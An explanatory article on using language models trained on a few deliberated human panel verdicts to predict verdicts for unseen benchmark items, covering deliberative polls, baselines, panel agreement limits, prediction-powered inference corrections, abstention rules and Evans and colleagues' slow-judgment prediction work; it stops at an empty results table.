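# Predicting Deliberated Human Verdicts on New Items

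## What it means to predict a deliberated verdict

A deliberated verdict is the judgment people reach on a question after they have had information, time and discussion. It can be a decision that a group makes together, or the spread of opinions its members hold at the end. Such verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, so several research groups have studied whether a statistical model can predict what people would conclude. Recent work usually uses a language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text.

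Such predictions can be used in benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with reference answers on which developers score AI systems. Suppose a benchmark holds 2,000 moral and policy questions, and its maintainers can put only 200 of them, the deliberated subset, to human panels. A model learns from those 200 verdicts and then predicts a verdict for each of the other 1,800 questions, which are unseen items because its training included no deliberated verdicts on them. Each prediction becomes an extrapolated label, used in place of a panel's verdict. The maintainers also need some held-out deliberations, which are real panel deliberations whose verdicts are kept out of training and used only to test or correct the predictions. Whether an extrapolated label can have the same authority as a real verdict is a separate question, about legitimacy.

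How many items a project can afford depends on what it counts as deliberation. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, ran a fairly cheap version. They put 2,788 people in the United States into groups of four and paid them $10 an hour. Each group spent 25 to 30 minutes online on one of 107 topics. That is about 26 people and $125 in wages per topic, so 2,000 topics would cost about $250,000 at the same rate. Events with briefing materials, expert panels and a representative sample require much more from everyone involved. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, note that the time and resources needed limit how often anyone can hold them.

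### What deliberation adds to a survey answer

A survey respondent answers based on what they already have in mind. Before answering, a person who deliberates reads about the question, has time to think, and hears the reasons of people who started with a different view.

The best-known way to measure the difference is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the procedure. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens on a set of proposals to record their pre-deliberation opinions. The participants then receive balanced educational material, discuss the proposals in small groups and question competing experts. At the end they answer the survey again, which records their post-deliberation opinions. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab alone has held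 more than 150 such polls.

People also change their answers between surveys without deliberating, so a careful poll adds a control group that only fills in the two surveys. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, analysed two large online polls of this kind, both run in collaboration with Meta. In the 2022 poll, 6,342 people from 32 countries deliberated about safety and governance in the metaverse, and 6,101 people served as controls. Both groups answered 71 opinion questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Disagreement, measured as the variance of the answers, rose on only 2 questions among the controls. Among those who deliberated, it rose on 28 and fell on 43. A useful model therefore has to predict, for each question, whether deliberation will increase or reduce disagreement.

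The outcome also seems to depend partly on who is in the room. In a third event, at American colleges, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). Where the average statement in a room was one point more supportive, the room's average opinion moved about 1.6 points further towards support on the 0–10 scale. Participants who had said nothing on that agenda item also moved, by about 1.2 points. These are correlations, and the briefing material may have shaped both the discussion and the final answers. Still, two panels can reach different verdicts on the same item, which limits how often any model can match a single panel.

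### Four targets

"The verdict" of a discussion can mean at least four things. In an invented example, five people discuss whether their city should ban cars from its centre. Each rates the ban from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), with 5 as neutral. Ana starts at 2, Ben and Carl at 4, Dora at 7 and Eva at 8. During the discussion, Ana, Ben and Carl come to support the ban, while Eva turns against it after learning that it has no exemption for disabled drivers. Ana finishes at 7, Eva at 0 and the other three at 6.

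| Target | Before the discussion | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group decision, by majority | Against, 3 to 2 | In favour, 4 to 1 |
| Mean opinion | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Full distribution | 2, 4, 4, 7, 8 | 0, 6, 6, 6, 7 |
| One person's answer (Eva) | 8 | 0 |

A benchmark that records the majority decision gets the label "yes". If it records the mean instead, the label is "neutral", and its maintainers might conclude that the discussion had no effect. The distribution shows four mild supporters and one firm opponent, and Eva's own answer is "no". The group decision also depends on the voting rule, because the panel would have reached no verdict if it had needed unanimity.

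The project has to choose its prediction target before training, because a model can predict one target well and another poorly. The group decision is the natural label if the benchmark scores AI answers as right or wrong, but a benchmark meant to preserve disagreement needs the distribution of verdicts.

One person's final answer is probably the hardest of the four to predict. Goyal and colleagues measured how well participants kept their order relative to one another using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs who stay in the same order minus the share who swap. On the median question in the 2022 poll it was 0.248, meaning about 62% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% for random answers. Among the controls, who never deliberated, it was 0.296, or about 65%. Most of the reshuffling therefore also happened without deliberation, and a model has little hope of predicting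 that kind of noise. Much of it cancels out in a mean over thousands of people.

### What the model receives as input

Studies in this area differ greatly in what they give the model when it predicts, and this determines whether their results apply to the 1,800 leftover questions.

The simplest input is the text of the item. The model, trained on 200 question-verdict pairs, receives only the new question. This is the only setup that needs no new human data for each item.

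The input can also include quick survey answers about the item. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) studies problems of this kind. Its code repository, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, gives the example of a headline about a city council that impeaches its mayor. Anyone can guess in seconds whether the story is true, but most people would have to do some research to be sure. Although each guess is quick, collecting 50 for each of 1,800 items still means collecting 90,000 answers.

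The richest input is the participants' profiles together with their first opinions. Chuang and colleagues built a simulated twin of each participant and gave it that person's demographic details, first opinion, written reasons and first public post. Jang and colleagues built agents from the records of 498 respondents to the opening survey of a 2017 Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. Profiles can be reused across items, but a project that relies on first opinions must recruit people and survey them on every item, so it avoids only the discussion.

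Even knowing people's first opinions may not help much in predicting what they will agree on after discussion. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used labels that two experts gave to tutors' utterances in online lessons, first separately and then by agreement. The experts initially disagreed on 336 utterances. For each of these, the researchers gave two GPT-4o agents one expert's original label each and let them debate for up to ten rounds. The debates ended on the experts' agreed label in 52.1% of cases, counting 38 unresolved debates as errors. When the agents also received personas drawn from the experts' doctoral theses, the figure was 47.6%. If the agreed label was always one of the two starting labels, choosing between them at random would be right about 50% of the time.

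### New people, new groups and new items

A model can generalize in three ways, and success at one says little about the others.

With new people, the model predicts how one more panel member will answer an item, and its training data includes the other members' final answers to that item. With new groups, everyone on the panel is new but earlier panels have already discussed the item, so repeating the earlier verdict may work well. With new items, the model has no earlier verdict to repeat, so it has to apply something it learned from other questions, as it must when labelling the rest of a benchmark.

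Chuang and colleagues tested both of the harder cases. In their group split, they trained the model on 565 groups and tested it on 132 new ones, with topics that were already in the training data. In their topic split, they trained it on 75 topics and tested it on 32 others, and the groups were new as well. Only the topic split resembles the case of the 1,800 leftover questions.

New items differ in how closely they resemble the items a model has learned from. The 65 policy proposals that Hewitt and colleagues took from four deliberative polls fall under 12 topics, and one of those topics has separate proposals for ending greenhouse gas emissions from coal, from oil and from natural gas. If a model learned the verdicts on coal and oil, it would be easy for it to predict the verdict on gas, although that item is technically unseen. That is a fair test if most of the 1,800 questions closely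 resemble some of the 200 deliberated ones, but it greatly overstates how well the model would do on a subject that the 200 don't cover at all.

### Two baselines

Accuracy figures mean little without a comparison, and two crude ones matter here.

The persistence baseline predicts that each person's opinion after deliberation will be the same as before. How hard it is to beat depends on what is being predicted. On the invented panel, it gets the majority decision wrong and the mean exactly right, and its predictions for the five individuals are off by 3.6 points on average.

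Persistence, the prediction that people keep their initial opinions, is probably very hard to beat in short discussions. Chuang and colleagues fitted a classic averaging model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which each person's opinion after a round is a weighted mix of their own view and their partner's. For private opinions, the best weight on one's own view was 0.92 to 0.93 per round. After three rounds, the initial opinion still has roughly 80% of the weight, which is close to persistence. Their baselines did not include persistence itself, an awkward gap given how little people's opinions changed.

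Persistence gives no prediction for someone who began with "no opinion", as participants did in 7.3% of answers in the 2022 Meta poll. It also ignores the small change in answers that comes from asking twice, so if there is a control group, a stricter version would add that group's average change.

The base-rate baseline ignores the item and always predicts the most common verdict in the training set. If panels approved 130 of the 200 proposals, it predicts "approve" for all 1,800 new proposals and should be right about 65% of the time. Real data can be more lopsided. In the 2023 Meta poll on generative AI, disagreement decreased on 40 of 44 questions among participants who deliberated. Always predicting a decrease would have been right 91% of the time on that poll and 61% on the 2022 poll.

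A model that beats neither baseline shows no sign of having learned about deliberation, since its predictions are no better than copying the first survey or giving every item the same label. Beating only the base rate is weak evidence, because the model may have learned only what the public thinks before any discussion. Losing to persistence is not always a serious failure, because persistence needs a fresh survey on every item, while a model that works from text alone has no first opinions to copy. A fairer check would be to train an identical model on the *pre*-deliberation answers to the same 200 items. If it predicts the held-out verdicts just as well, the panels' discussions added nothing to the labels and the maintainers could have run a survey instead.

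### What published work covers

The full method is to have people deliberate on a subset of items, train a model on their verdicts, use the model to label the remaining items, and check a sample of those labels against new deliberations. No published project appears to have done all four steps on a benchmark of moral or policy questions. The evidence for the method comes from studies that each test one part of it.

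In 2018, Evans and colleagues set out to predict judgments that people reach through analysis, outside information and discussion with others. McKillop (2019), in *Predicting the Outcome of Deliberative Democracy*, proposed using features of neighbouring utterances to forecast how deliberative dialogues end. The preliminary results covered only the recognition of agreement between speakers, with F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.64 (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1).

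Chuang and colleagues come closest in training and testing with unseen topics, but their models start from each participant's first opinion and the discussions last under half an hour. Hewitt and colleagues have the right sort of verdicts, from real deliberative polls, but trained no predictor. Instead, they had 4,088 people talk with chatbots about the 65 proposals and found that opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls.

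Models with no training on deliberated verdicts have done poorly in other researchers' tests. The agents of Jang and colleagues reproduced neither the Korean panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) reports that simulated partisans running on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, became more hostile to the other party after reading balanced information, while real participants became less hostile. These failures are evidence against using an off-the-shelf model to simulate the public, but they do not show how well a model could predict the verdict on a new question from its text alone after learning from 200 real verdicts.

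## How held-out deliberations test and correct predicted labels

The maintainers of the 2,000-item benchmark can use held-out deliberations to measure how often the model's predictions are wrong. They can also use the size and direction of the errors to correct the totals that the benchmark reports, such as the share of items people would call acceptable after deliberating. Both uses fail if information about the held-out verdicts has reached the model indirectly, so the method of splitting the data comes first.

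### Splitting by item, cluster and participant

If 200 panels of five people each discuss one item, and the project sets aside a random fifth of the 1,000 final answers as a test set, 99.8% of the test answers will have at least one panel-mate's answer to the same item in the training set. This kind of random split is the easiest way to get a test set, and Evans and colleagues used it for slow judgments in 2018.

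A lookup table shows how much accuracy a model can gain when the test items also appear in training. If every panel splits four to one and half of the panels lean towards "acceptable", a table that stores only the most common training answer for each item gets about 76% of the test answers right. On unseen items it has no stored answer and gets 50%.

The first remedy is to keep all answers about an item on the same side of the split. Information can still leak between similar items, like the proposals on coal, oil and natural gas, so a stricter split keeps whole clusters of related items together, as Chuang and colleagues did with their topics. Each participant should also stay on one side. If the same people sit on training and test panels, their habits shape the verdicts on both sides, and the model will seem to agree with panels more than it would with a panel of new people. A simple design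 is to give each panel a block of related items and keep both the block and the panel's members on one side.

The right coarseness for the clusters depends on how the maintainers picked the deliberated subset. If the 200 items are a random sample of the 2,000, many of the 1,800 leftover items have a closely similar item among the 200, and a test that removes all similar items underestimates how well the model will perform in use. If the maintainers picked whole topics, the leftover items belong to topics that no panel has deliberated on, so the test has to withhold whole topics too.

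The split also determines how much evidence there is. Eighty held-out items with five panellists each give 80 verdicts, and treating them as 400 independent data points makes the error bars far too small. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) addresses a similar mismatch in search engines, where people judge single documents but the score is calculated for a whole query, so the standard correction has to be reworked. If the 80 items form 20 clusters of four, and the model's errors within a cluster correlate at 0.3, they carry only about as much information as 42 unrelated items.

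### The panel agreement ceiling

A short calculation shows how far disagreement between panels limits any model. Call the verdict that most panels would reach on an item its usual verdict, and let *e* be the probability that a single panel departs from it. Two panels agree when both reach the usual verdict or both depart from it. On yes-or-no items, with panels that depart independently, the agreement rate *A* is

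*A* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

A model that always predicts the usual verdict matches a single panel with probability 1 − *e*. Solving the equation for that quantity gives the panel agreement ceiling:

1 − *e* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

If two panels agree on 80% of items, *e* is about 0.113 and the ceiling is about 89%. A model that matches held-out panels 85% of the time therefore predicts a panel's verdict better than a second panel would.

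The formula assumes that panels depart equally often on every item, which gives the highest possible ceiling. If panels instead always agreed on 60% of the items and their verdicts were coin flips on the other 40%, they would still agree 80% of the time overall, but no model could match more than 80% of verdicts. Other mixtures give ceilings in between, so an agreement rate of 80% shows only that the ceiling is between 80% and 89%.

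To estimate *A*, the project has to give some items to two panels. This is expensive, and the estimate is rough. With 40 repeated items and 80% agreement, the 95% interval for *A* runs from about 68% to 92%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 80% to 96% even under the favourable assumption.

### How often real panels agree

Mock juries provide the most direct measurements of how often separate deliberations agree, because researchers can show the same trial to many juries. In the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, 32 juries watched a filmed rape trial and another 32 watched an assault trial. On the rape trial, 24 juries acquitted, 4 convicted and 4 reached no verdict. On the assault trial, 26 acquitted, 3 convicted and 3 reached no verdict. Two randomly chosen juries that reached a verdict would agree 75% of the time on the rape trial and 81% on the assault trial. If "no verdict"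 counts as a third outcome, agreement between juries drops to 58% and 67%. A model that always predicted acquittal would have matched 86% of the verdicts reached on the rape trial and 90% on the assault trial.

These figures are probably lower than most benchmarks would show. The Scottish Government study deliberately used finely balanced trials, and its juries differed in size, in the majority they needed and in the verdicts available to them. But agreement can also be much lower. The Justice Gap, a magazine about law and justice, reports that ten mock juries watched the same reconstructed rape trial and split five to five, so no single predicted verdict could have matched more than half of them.

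Real trials have no second jury, but researchers have asked presiding judges what verdict they would have given. PoliSciData's *Do Judges and Juries See Cases Differently?* pools three such studies covering 4,185 trials. Excluding deadlocked juries, judge and jury agreed in about 79% of cases. Judges would have convicted in 56% of the cases where the jury acquitted, but would have acquitted in only 4% of those where it convicted. Judges therefore leaned more toward conviction than juries did, which violates the formula's assumption that both verdicts are noisy readings of the same usual verdict.

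A test of consistency also has to repeat the same item, not a similar one. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared decisions on pairs of similar cases and found that most judges decided both cases alike 60% to 80% of the time, while different judges did so about 50% to 60% of the time. Some of that inconsistency may reflect real differences between the cases. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) reconvened the same online juries on similar cases under new pseudonyms and found them as consistent as individuals. That result is encouraging, but a benchmark needs to measure whether a different panel would agree, and this study tested whether the same panel would repeat its decision.

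The form of the question strongly affects how well a verdict can be predicted. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman had 509 six-person mock juries each discuss one of 15 personal injury cases for up to half an hour per verdict. Each jury gave both a punishment rating from 0 to 8 and an amount of punitive damages in dollars. Between randomly composed sets of juries, the ratings correlated at 0.69 and the dollar amounts at only 0.24. The highest correlation a model could reach with a single set of numerical verdicts is roughly the square root of the correlation between sets, or about 0.83 for the ratings and 0.49 for the awards. Much of the difference came from asking for a number with no upper limit. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) reported in *Deliberating about Dollars* that deliberation made the erratic dollar awards even less predictable.

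### Correcting the benchmark's average

Many uses of a benchmark need only an overall figure, such as the share of items that human panels would accept. If the model labels 62% of the items that no panel has judged "acceptable", the maintainers could use that figure, which may be biased, or estimate the share from the human verdicts alone, which are few.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. For an average, their estimator is

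corrected average = (mean prediction on the *N* unlabelled items) + (mean of verdict minus prediction on the *n* held-out items)

with "acceptable" counted as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0. The second term measures the model's average error, and adding it removes that error from the first term. If the model accepts ten items in a hundred too many, the held-out verdicts will show the same excess, apart from sampling error. The variance also has two parts:

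variance = (variance of verdict minus prediction) / *n* + (variance of the predictions) / *N*

The 95% interval is the corrected average plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. With 1,800 unlabelled items, the second part of the variance is tiny, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from how much the model's errors vary across the few held-out items. A poor model widens the interval but does not bias the estimate.

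Survey statisticians have known this formula since the 1970s as the difference estimator. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two are identical. The survey version fits a benchmark well because it treats the items as a fixed list, so the only randomness is in which items went to panels. The second part of the variance then disappears, and the first shrinks slightly because the project has already checked part of the list.

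*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method's assumptions. The held-out items must come from the same population as the unlabelled ones, the model must not have learned from the held-out verdicts, and the model's inputs must be available for every item. The method makes no assumption about the model's accuracy.

Breaking the second assumption does the most damage, and the cause is the hardest to see. If a model has memorised all 200 verdicts and is then tested on them, it makes no errors, so the correction is zero. The maintainers then report 62% with an interval of plus or minus 2 points, however wrong the other labels are. The effect is milder in real cases. When Song and colleagues reused training data in an analysis of house prices, their intervals were too narrow and missed the true value more often than they should have.

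### A worked example

Of the 200 deliberated items, a random 120 are used to train the model and 80 are held out. The model predicts that 62% of the 1,800 leftover items are acceptable. It makes 24 errors on the held-out items, predicting "acceptable" 16 times where the panel said "unacceptable" and the reverse 8 times. The average of verdict minus prediction is (8 − 16) / 80, or −10 points, so the corrected share of acceptable leftover items is 52%.

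The interval comes from the differences between verdict and prediction, which are 1 or −1 on the 24 errors and 0 elsewhere. Their variance is 24/80 − 0.10², or 0.29. Dividing by 80 and adding the term for the 1,800 predictions (0.62 × 0.38 / 1,800) gives about 0.0038. The square root of that is the standard error, 0.061, and the interval extends about twice as far on each side, or plus or minus 12 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the same variance for yes-or-no labels, in terms of false positives and false negatives, in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

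The 80 held-out verdicts alone would give an interval of plus or minus 11 points. Using the 120 training verdicts and the model's 1,800 predictions made the estimate slightly worse.

If a better model makes 6 errors of the first kind and 2 of the second, the corrected share is 57%, plus or minus 7 points. That margin is narrower than the 80 held-out verdicts give alone, but the fair comparison is with all 200 verdicts the project paid for. Averaging those without training a model also gives about plus or minus 7 points.

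| | 24 errors in 80 | 8 errors in 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own share, uncorrected | 62% | 62% |
| Corrected share | 52% ± 12 | 57% ± 7 |
| Interval from the 80 held-out verdicts alone | ± 11 | ± 11 |
| Interval from all 200 verdicts alone | ± 7 | ± 7 |
| Corrected interval with cross-fitting | ± 8 | ± 5 |

The better model matches 90% of the held-out verdicts, which is about as good as any model can get if two panels agree on 80% of items. So for this benchmark and this split, even a nearly perfect predictor would leave the maintainers no better off than they would have been without one.

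Song and colleagues show that, when the labelled fraction is small, the correction beats using the held-out verdicts alone only if the variance of the model's predictions is less than twice their covariance with the verdicts. For yes-or-no labels, this means that the panels' acceptance rate must be more than 50 percentage points higher for items the model calls acceptable than for items it calls unacceptable. Suppose that both models call 50 of the 80 held-out items acceptable. With the weaker model, panels accepted 34 of those 50 and 8 of the other 30, a gap of 41 points, which is too small. With the better model, they accepted 44 of the 50 and 2 of the 30, a gap of 81 points, which meets the condition.

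Later versions protect against weak models by giving the predictions only partial weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight makes it no less precise than the human labels alone. For the weaker model, the best weight is about 0.4, which narrows the interval from 12 points to 10, one point narrower than with no model. The weight has to be estimated from the data, so very small samples can lose even this gain. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data that the correlation between predictions and verdicts must exceed 1/√(*n* − 2) for the predictions to improve precision. This threshold is 0.11 with 80 held-out verdicts and 0.24 with 20.

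The Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older method from medical testing, does much worse here. It estimates the true share of "acceptable" verdicts from the 62% and the model's rates of correct "acceptable" and correct "unacceptable" labels. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, its variance is always larger than that of prediction-powered inference. By their formula, the weaker model's interval would be plus or minus 26 points.

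### Letting every verdict train and test

Much of the loss in the example comes from the split, which leaves 120 verdicts out of the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) avoids this with cross-fitting. In the paper's usual setup, the project divides the 200 verdicts into ten groups of 20 and trains ten copies of the model, each on nine of the groups. Each copy then predicts the verdicts in the group it did not train on, so all 200 can be used in the correction. For the leftover items, the project averages the ten copies' predictions.

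If the error rates stay the same, the better model's interval shrinks from 7 points to about 5. Reaching that width with human verdicts alone would take almost 400 deliberated items, nearly twice the 200 used here. The weaker model's interval shrinks to 8 points, which is still wider than the 7 points from the 200 verdicts alone. Each copy may also be somewhat more accurate than the original model because it trains on 180 verdicts instead of 120.

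Zrnic and Candès used the method to estimate the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015, from satellite images of the whole region and a few hundred plots that people had checked on the ground. Across 100 random divisions of the data, cross-fitting gave narrower intervals than either the ground checks alone or a single split into training and test plots.

Each of the ten groups must still consist of whole clusters and whole panels. The maintainers also can't use all 200 verdicts to choose anything the ten copies share, such as the prompt or the training settings. The correction applies to the average of the ten copies. If the maintainers instead publish labels from an eleventh model trained on all 200 verdicts, they are assuming that it makes similar errors.

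### The average is right and the labels are still wrong

The correction changes only the benchmark's total, not the individual labels. With the weaker model, about 540 of the 1,800 extrapolated labels (30%) disagree with what a panel would have said, and the corrected share of 52% doesn't identify which ones. With the better model, about 180 disagree. Given the ceiling, some of these disagreements would occur with any one panel, but an outsider can't tell them apart from the model's mistakes.

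Removing a model's overall lean does not make its verdicts on single items reliable. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models saw a few worked examples in the prompt, then judged whether answers were correct. Examples skewed towards acceptance raised the measured accuracy on one video question-answering benchmark by 26.8 points. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge's verdicts on single items remained unreliable.

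This is a serious limit because benchmarks are usually used to score AI systems item by item, and wrong labels can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one system always gives the same answer as the weaker labelling model, and another always gives the panel's answer. Against the extrapolated labels, the first scores 100% and the second 70%. Against the panels' verdicts, the scores would be reversed. Systems built on the same underlying model as the labeller could well share many of its errors, so a milder version of this problem is plausible.

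A single correction for all systems doesn't repair the ranking, because it moves every score by the same amount. Mozer derives the equivalent result for experiments with a treatment and a control group. The remaining bias equals the difference between the groups' average prediction errors, and collecting more labels does not reduce it. The maintainers therefore need a separate correction for each system. They run the system on the held-out items, compare its agreement with the predicted labels to its agreement with the panels, and adjust its score by the difference. This requires no new deliberations. Corrections by topic would require more, because 80 held-out verdicts across 12 topics average fewer than seven per topic.

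### When the panels got the contested items

So far the 200 deliberated items have been a random sample. In practice, maintainers would want to send panels the most contested items, because deliberating on questions with obvious answers seems wasteful. If they did, the model's errors on the deliberated items would be a poor guide to its errors on the rest.

Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 items are contested, and that the model overstates acceptance by 20 points on these and by 2 points on the rest. It labels 62% of the benchmark acceptable. Its average error is 6.5 points, so the true share is 55.5%. If the maintainers hold deliberations only on contested items, they will subtract 20 points and report 42%. Adding more panels on contested items would make them more confident in that estimate without bringing it closer to 55.5%.

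The maintainers can still favour contested items, provided that every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) gives this as the central condition of one such approach, *design-based supervised learning*. In the example, the maintainers might draw 120 of the 500 contested items and 80 of the 1,500 others. Each contested verdict then stands for about 4 items and each of the others for about 19. With those weights, the average error is 6.5 points, apart from sampling error, compared with 12.8 without them.

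Such a design can be more precise than a random sample of the same size. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) recommend collecting labels where the model is uncertain and relying on its predictions where it is confident, and they show that the confidence intervals remain valid. According to *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026), the best probability of selecting an item is proportional to the expected size of the model's error on it.

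The method's weakness is that it requires guessing those errors in advance. If an item has a 1% chance of selection because the model's confidence appears high, but it is selected and the model is wrong, that one verdict gets a weight of 100 in the average. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) finds that poor uncertainty scores can produce very noisy estimates, and proposes mixing targeted and uniform sampling in proportions that depend on how good the scores are. With only 200 verdicts and a new kind of item, a large uniform share seems prudent.

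When nobody recorded how the items were chosen, the maintainers can try to reconstruct the weights. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reweights labelled cases by their odds of having been labelled, given their recorded features. This works if the features explain the choice, but not if, for example, someone picked items because an earlier panel had reached a surprising verdict on them. Song and colleagues found that when selection depends on the unseen outcome, every method they tried, including the plain average of the human labels, was biased.

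Known selection probabilities also make it possible to save money by mixing short deliberations with full ones. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) describes a method for data with three layers of labels: a machine label on every item, ordinary human labels on a random subset, and an expert ruling on a random part of that subset. Experts can review more of the items on which the ordinary labellers disagree, as long as the items they agree on keep a known chance of review. A benchmark could use short online discussions as the middle layer and full deliberative panels as the top one. The method defines the right answer as whatever the final procedure would decide, which suits deliberated verdicts. In simulations, it reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert rulings alone. The simulations had 50,000 items, with human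 labels on about 5,000, so the benefit may be smaller for a benchmark with 200 deliberated items.

### When the model should abstain

Correcting the average cannot fix any single label, so the remaining option is to publish only the labels that are likely to be right. Selecting them requires a calibrated model, which means that panels accept about 80% of the items to which the model gives an 80% chance of acceptance, and likewise at other levels. A calibrated model's confidence already reflects the ceiling. If one panel in nine departs from an item's usual verdict, the correct confidence in that verdict is 89%, and a model that reports 99% is overconfident even when it predicts the usual verdict.

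Held-out verdicts can check this only roughly. When the 80 verdicts are sorted by confidence into five groups of 16, an acceptance rate of 80% in any one group is uncertain by about 20 points.

An abstention rule is easier to test because it needs only one threshold. Suppose the better model is confident on 50 of the 80 held-out items and gets 2 of them wrong, while its other 6 errors are among the remaining 30. If the maintainers publish labels only for confident predictions, they get about 1,125 labels with an expected 45 errors. This leaves 675 items unlabeled, more than three times as many as they were able to deliberate in the first place. The 4% error rate is also uncertain, and with 2 errors in 50 it could be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would require at least 59 confident held-out predictions with no errors. The maintainers also have to fix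 the threshold before they look at these verdicts, because a threshold chosen to eliminate errors on the held-out items will not do as well on new ones.

Besides a model's stated confidence, the maintainers could use agreement among several models to decide which predicted labels to publish. *Jagged Judges* (2026) had nine language models judge the same items and then tested how easily their verdicts changed under pressure and rewording. The size of the initial majority among the nine was the best predictor of which verdicts were unstable, with an average correlation of 0.59 in absolute value, against 0.42 for whether a model repeated its own answer. Disagreement among models is therefore a reason to abstain, and it is easy to measure. Unanimity is a weaker reason to publish, because models with similar training can share a mistake and the study measured stability, not agreement with a human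 panel. The maintainers would have to check on held-out deliberations whether large majorities go with fewer errors.

Abstention also leaves mostly easy items with labels, so an average over them is a poor guide to the items people argue over. To compute the total, the maintainers should keep the predictions for all 1,800 items, including those whose labels they withhold, and apply the correction to the full set.

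## Predicting one person's slow judgment from fast ones

Correcting a model's errors saves human effort only if the model is fairly accurate, and 200 deliberated verdicts are not much to train on. One way to get more training data is to add many quick answers to the few deliberated ones. Evans and colleagues tried this in 2018 with people working alone. They defined a fast judgment as an answer that takes about 30 seconds or less, and a slow judgment as one that may take long reasoning, research or discussion.

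The method relies on some fast answers being as good as slow ones. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a 2017 workshop talk, Evans gave the example of an imaginary participant, Alice. After 20 seconds, Alice puts the probability that Barack Obama will enforce Sharia law at 0%, and further research doesn't change that. She gives Mitt Romney's claim to have cut the government of Massachusetts a 50% probability at first and 0% after checking it thoroughly. If a model can learn which claims are like the one about Obama, it can rely on Alice's fast answers to those, and the project can spend its money on slow answers to claims like Romney's.

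### Why predict what people would conclude after reflection

AI safety was part of the motivation. Recommendation systems learn mostly from clicks and likes, which are fast judgments. Evans and colleagues give the example of a video lecture that seems useful at first glance but is full of errors that only careful research would reveal. In the talk, Evans argued that a system trained on fast judgments might do well at first, because they correlate with considered ones, but would eventually diverge from what people want on reflection.

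The alternative drew on a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for "approval-directed agents". Such a system takes the action that a person would rate highest after long thought, and Evans suggested five days as an example. Nobody can spend five days on every action, so the system has to predict the rating. Evans added that this training must compete with training on easily collected signals, such as clicks, in speed and in the amount of data it needs. Otherwise, developers would have a strong reason to keep using clicks.

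The research organisation Ought ran the project with Evans's group at Oxford. Its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, links the work to *iterated distillation and amplification*, in which developers repeatedly train a fast system to predict the judgments of people who have more and more help. Ought also wanted the predictions to stay well calibrated on unfamiliar questions, so that a system could detect when to ask a person for guidance.

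Researchers are still interested in judging AI by people's reflective views. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to assess an AI system's effect on someone by whether that person still supports the outcome later, after their preferences have changed. It does not specify how to elicit or infer that later view, which is the problem Evans and colleagues were working on.

### The tasks and the time limits

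Participants answered two kinds of question. In the Fermi comparisons, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi's rough estimates, they judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They could not look anything up. In the political task, they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and they could search the web. The correct answers for the political task came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

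Each participant gave a probability from 0 to 1 and could revise it twice. For Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds for the fast answer, another 60 for the medium one and another 180 for the slow one. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The Fermi data contain 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the political data contain 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements. That is only about three people per Fermi question and two per statement.

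Both tasks have factual answers, although the researchers were ultimately interested in judgments that depend on preferences. They also asked volunteers how useful machine-learning papers were for their own research, a question with no single right answer, but collected too little data to use.

To simulate a project with few slow answers, the researchers hid many of them from the models during training. "Light" masking kept the slow answers for about 10% of person-question pairs, while "heavy" masking kept only 3%, which left fewer than 200 slow answers on the Fermi questions and about 80 on the political statements.

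The models also rarely had the most useful clue, the person's own faster answer to the same question. For each slow answer in the test set, the researchers removed that person's medium answer to the question and, with 80% probability, their fast answer too. A model usually had to predict a person's slow answer from other people's answers to the question and from that person's answers to other questions. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether a person's first answer predicts their later one.

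### How well the models did

The researchers measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the person's slow answer. A model that always predicts 50% has an error of 0.138 on the Fermi questions and 0.137 on the political statements.

| Method | Fermi, all slow answers kept | Fermi, 3% kept | Politics, all slow answers kept | Politics, 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
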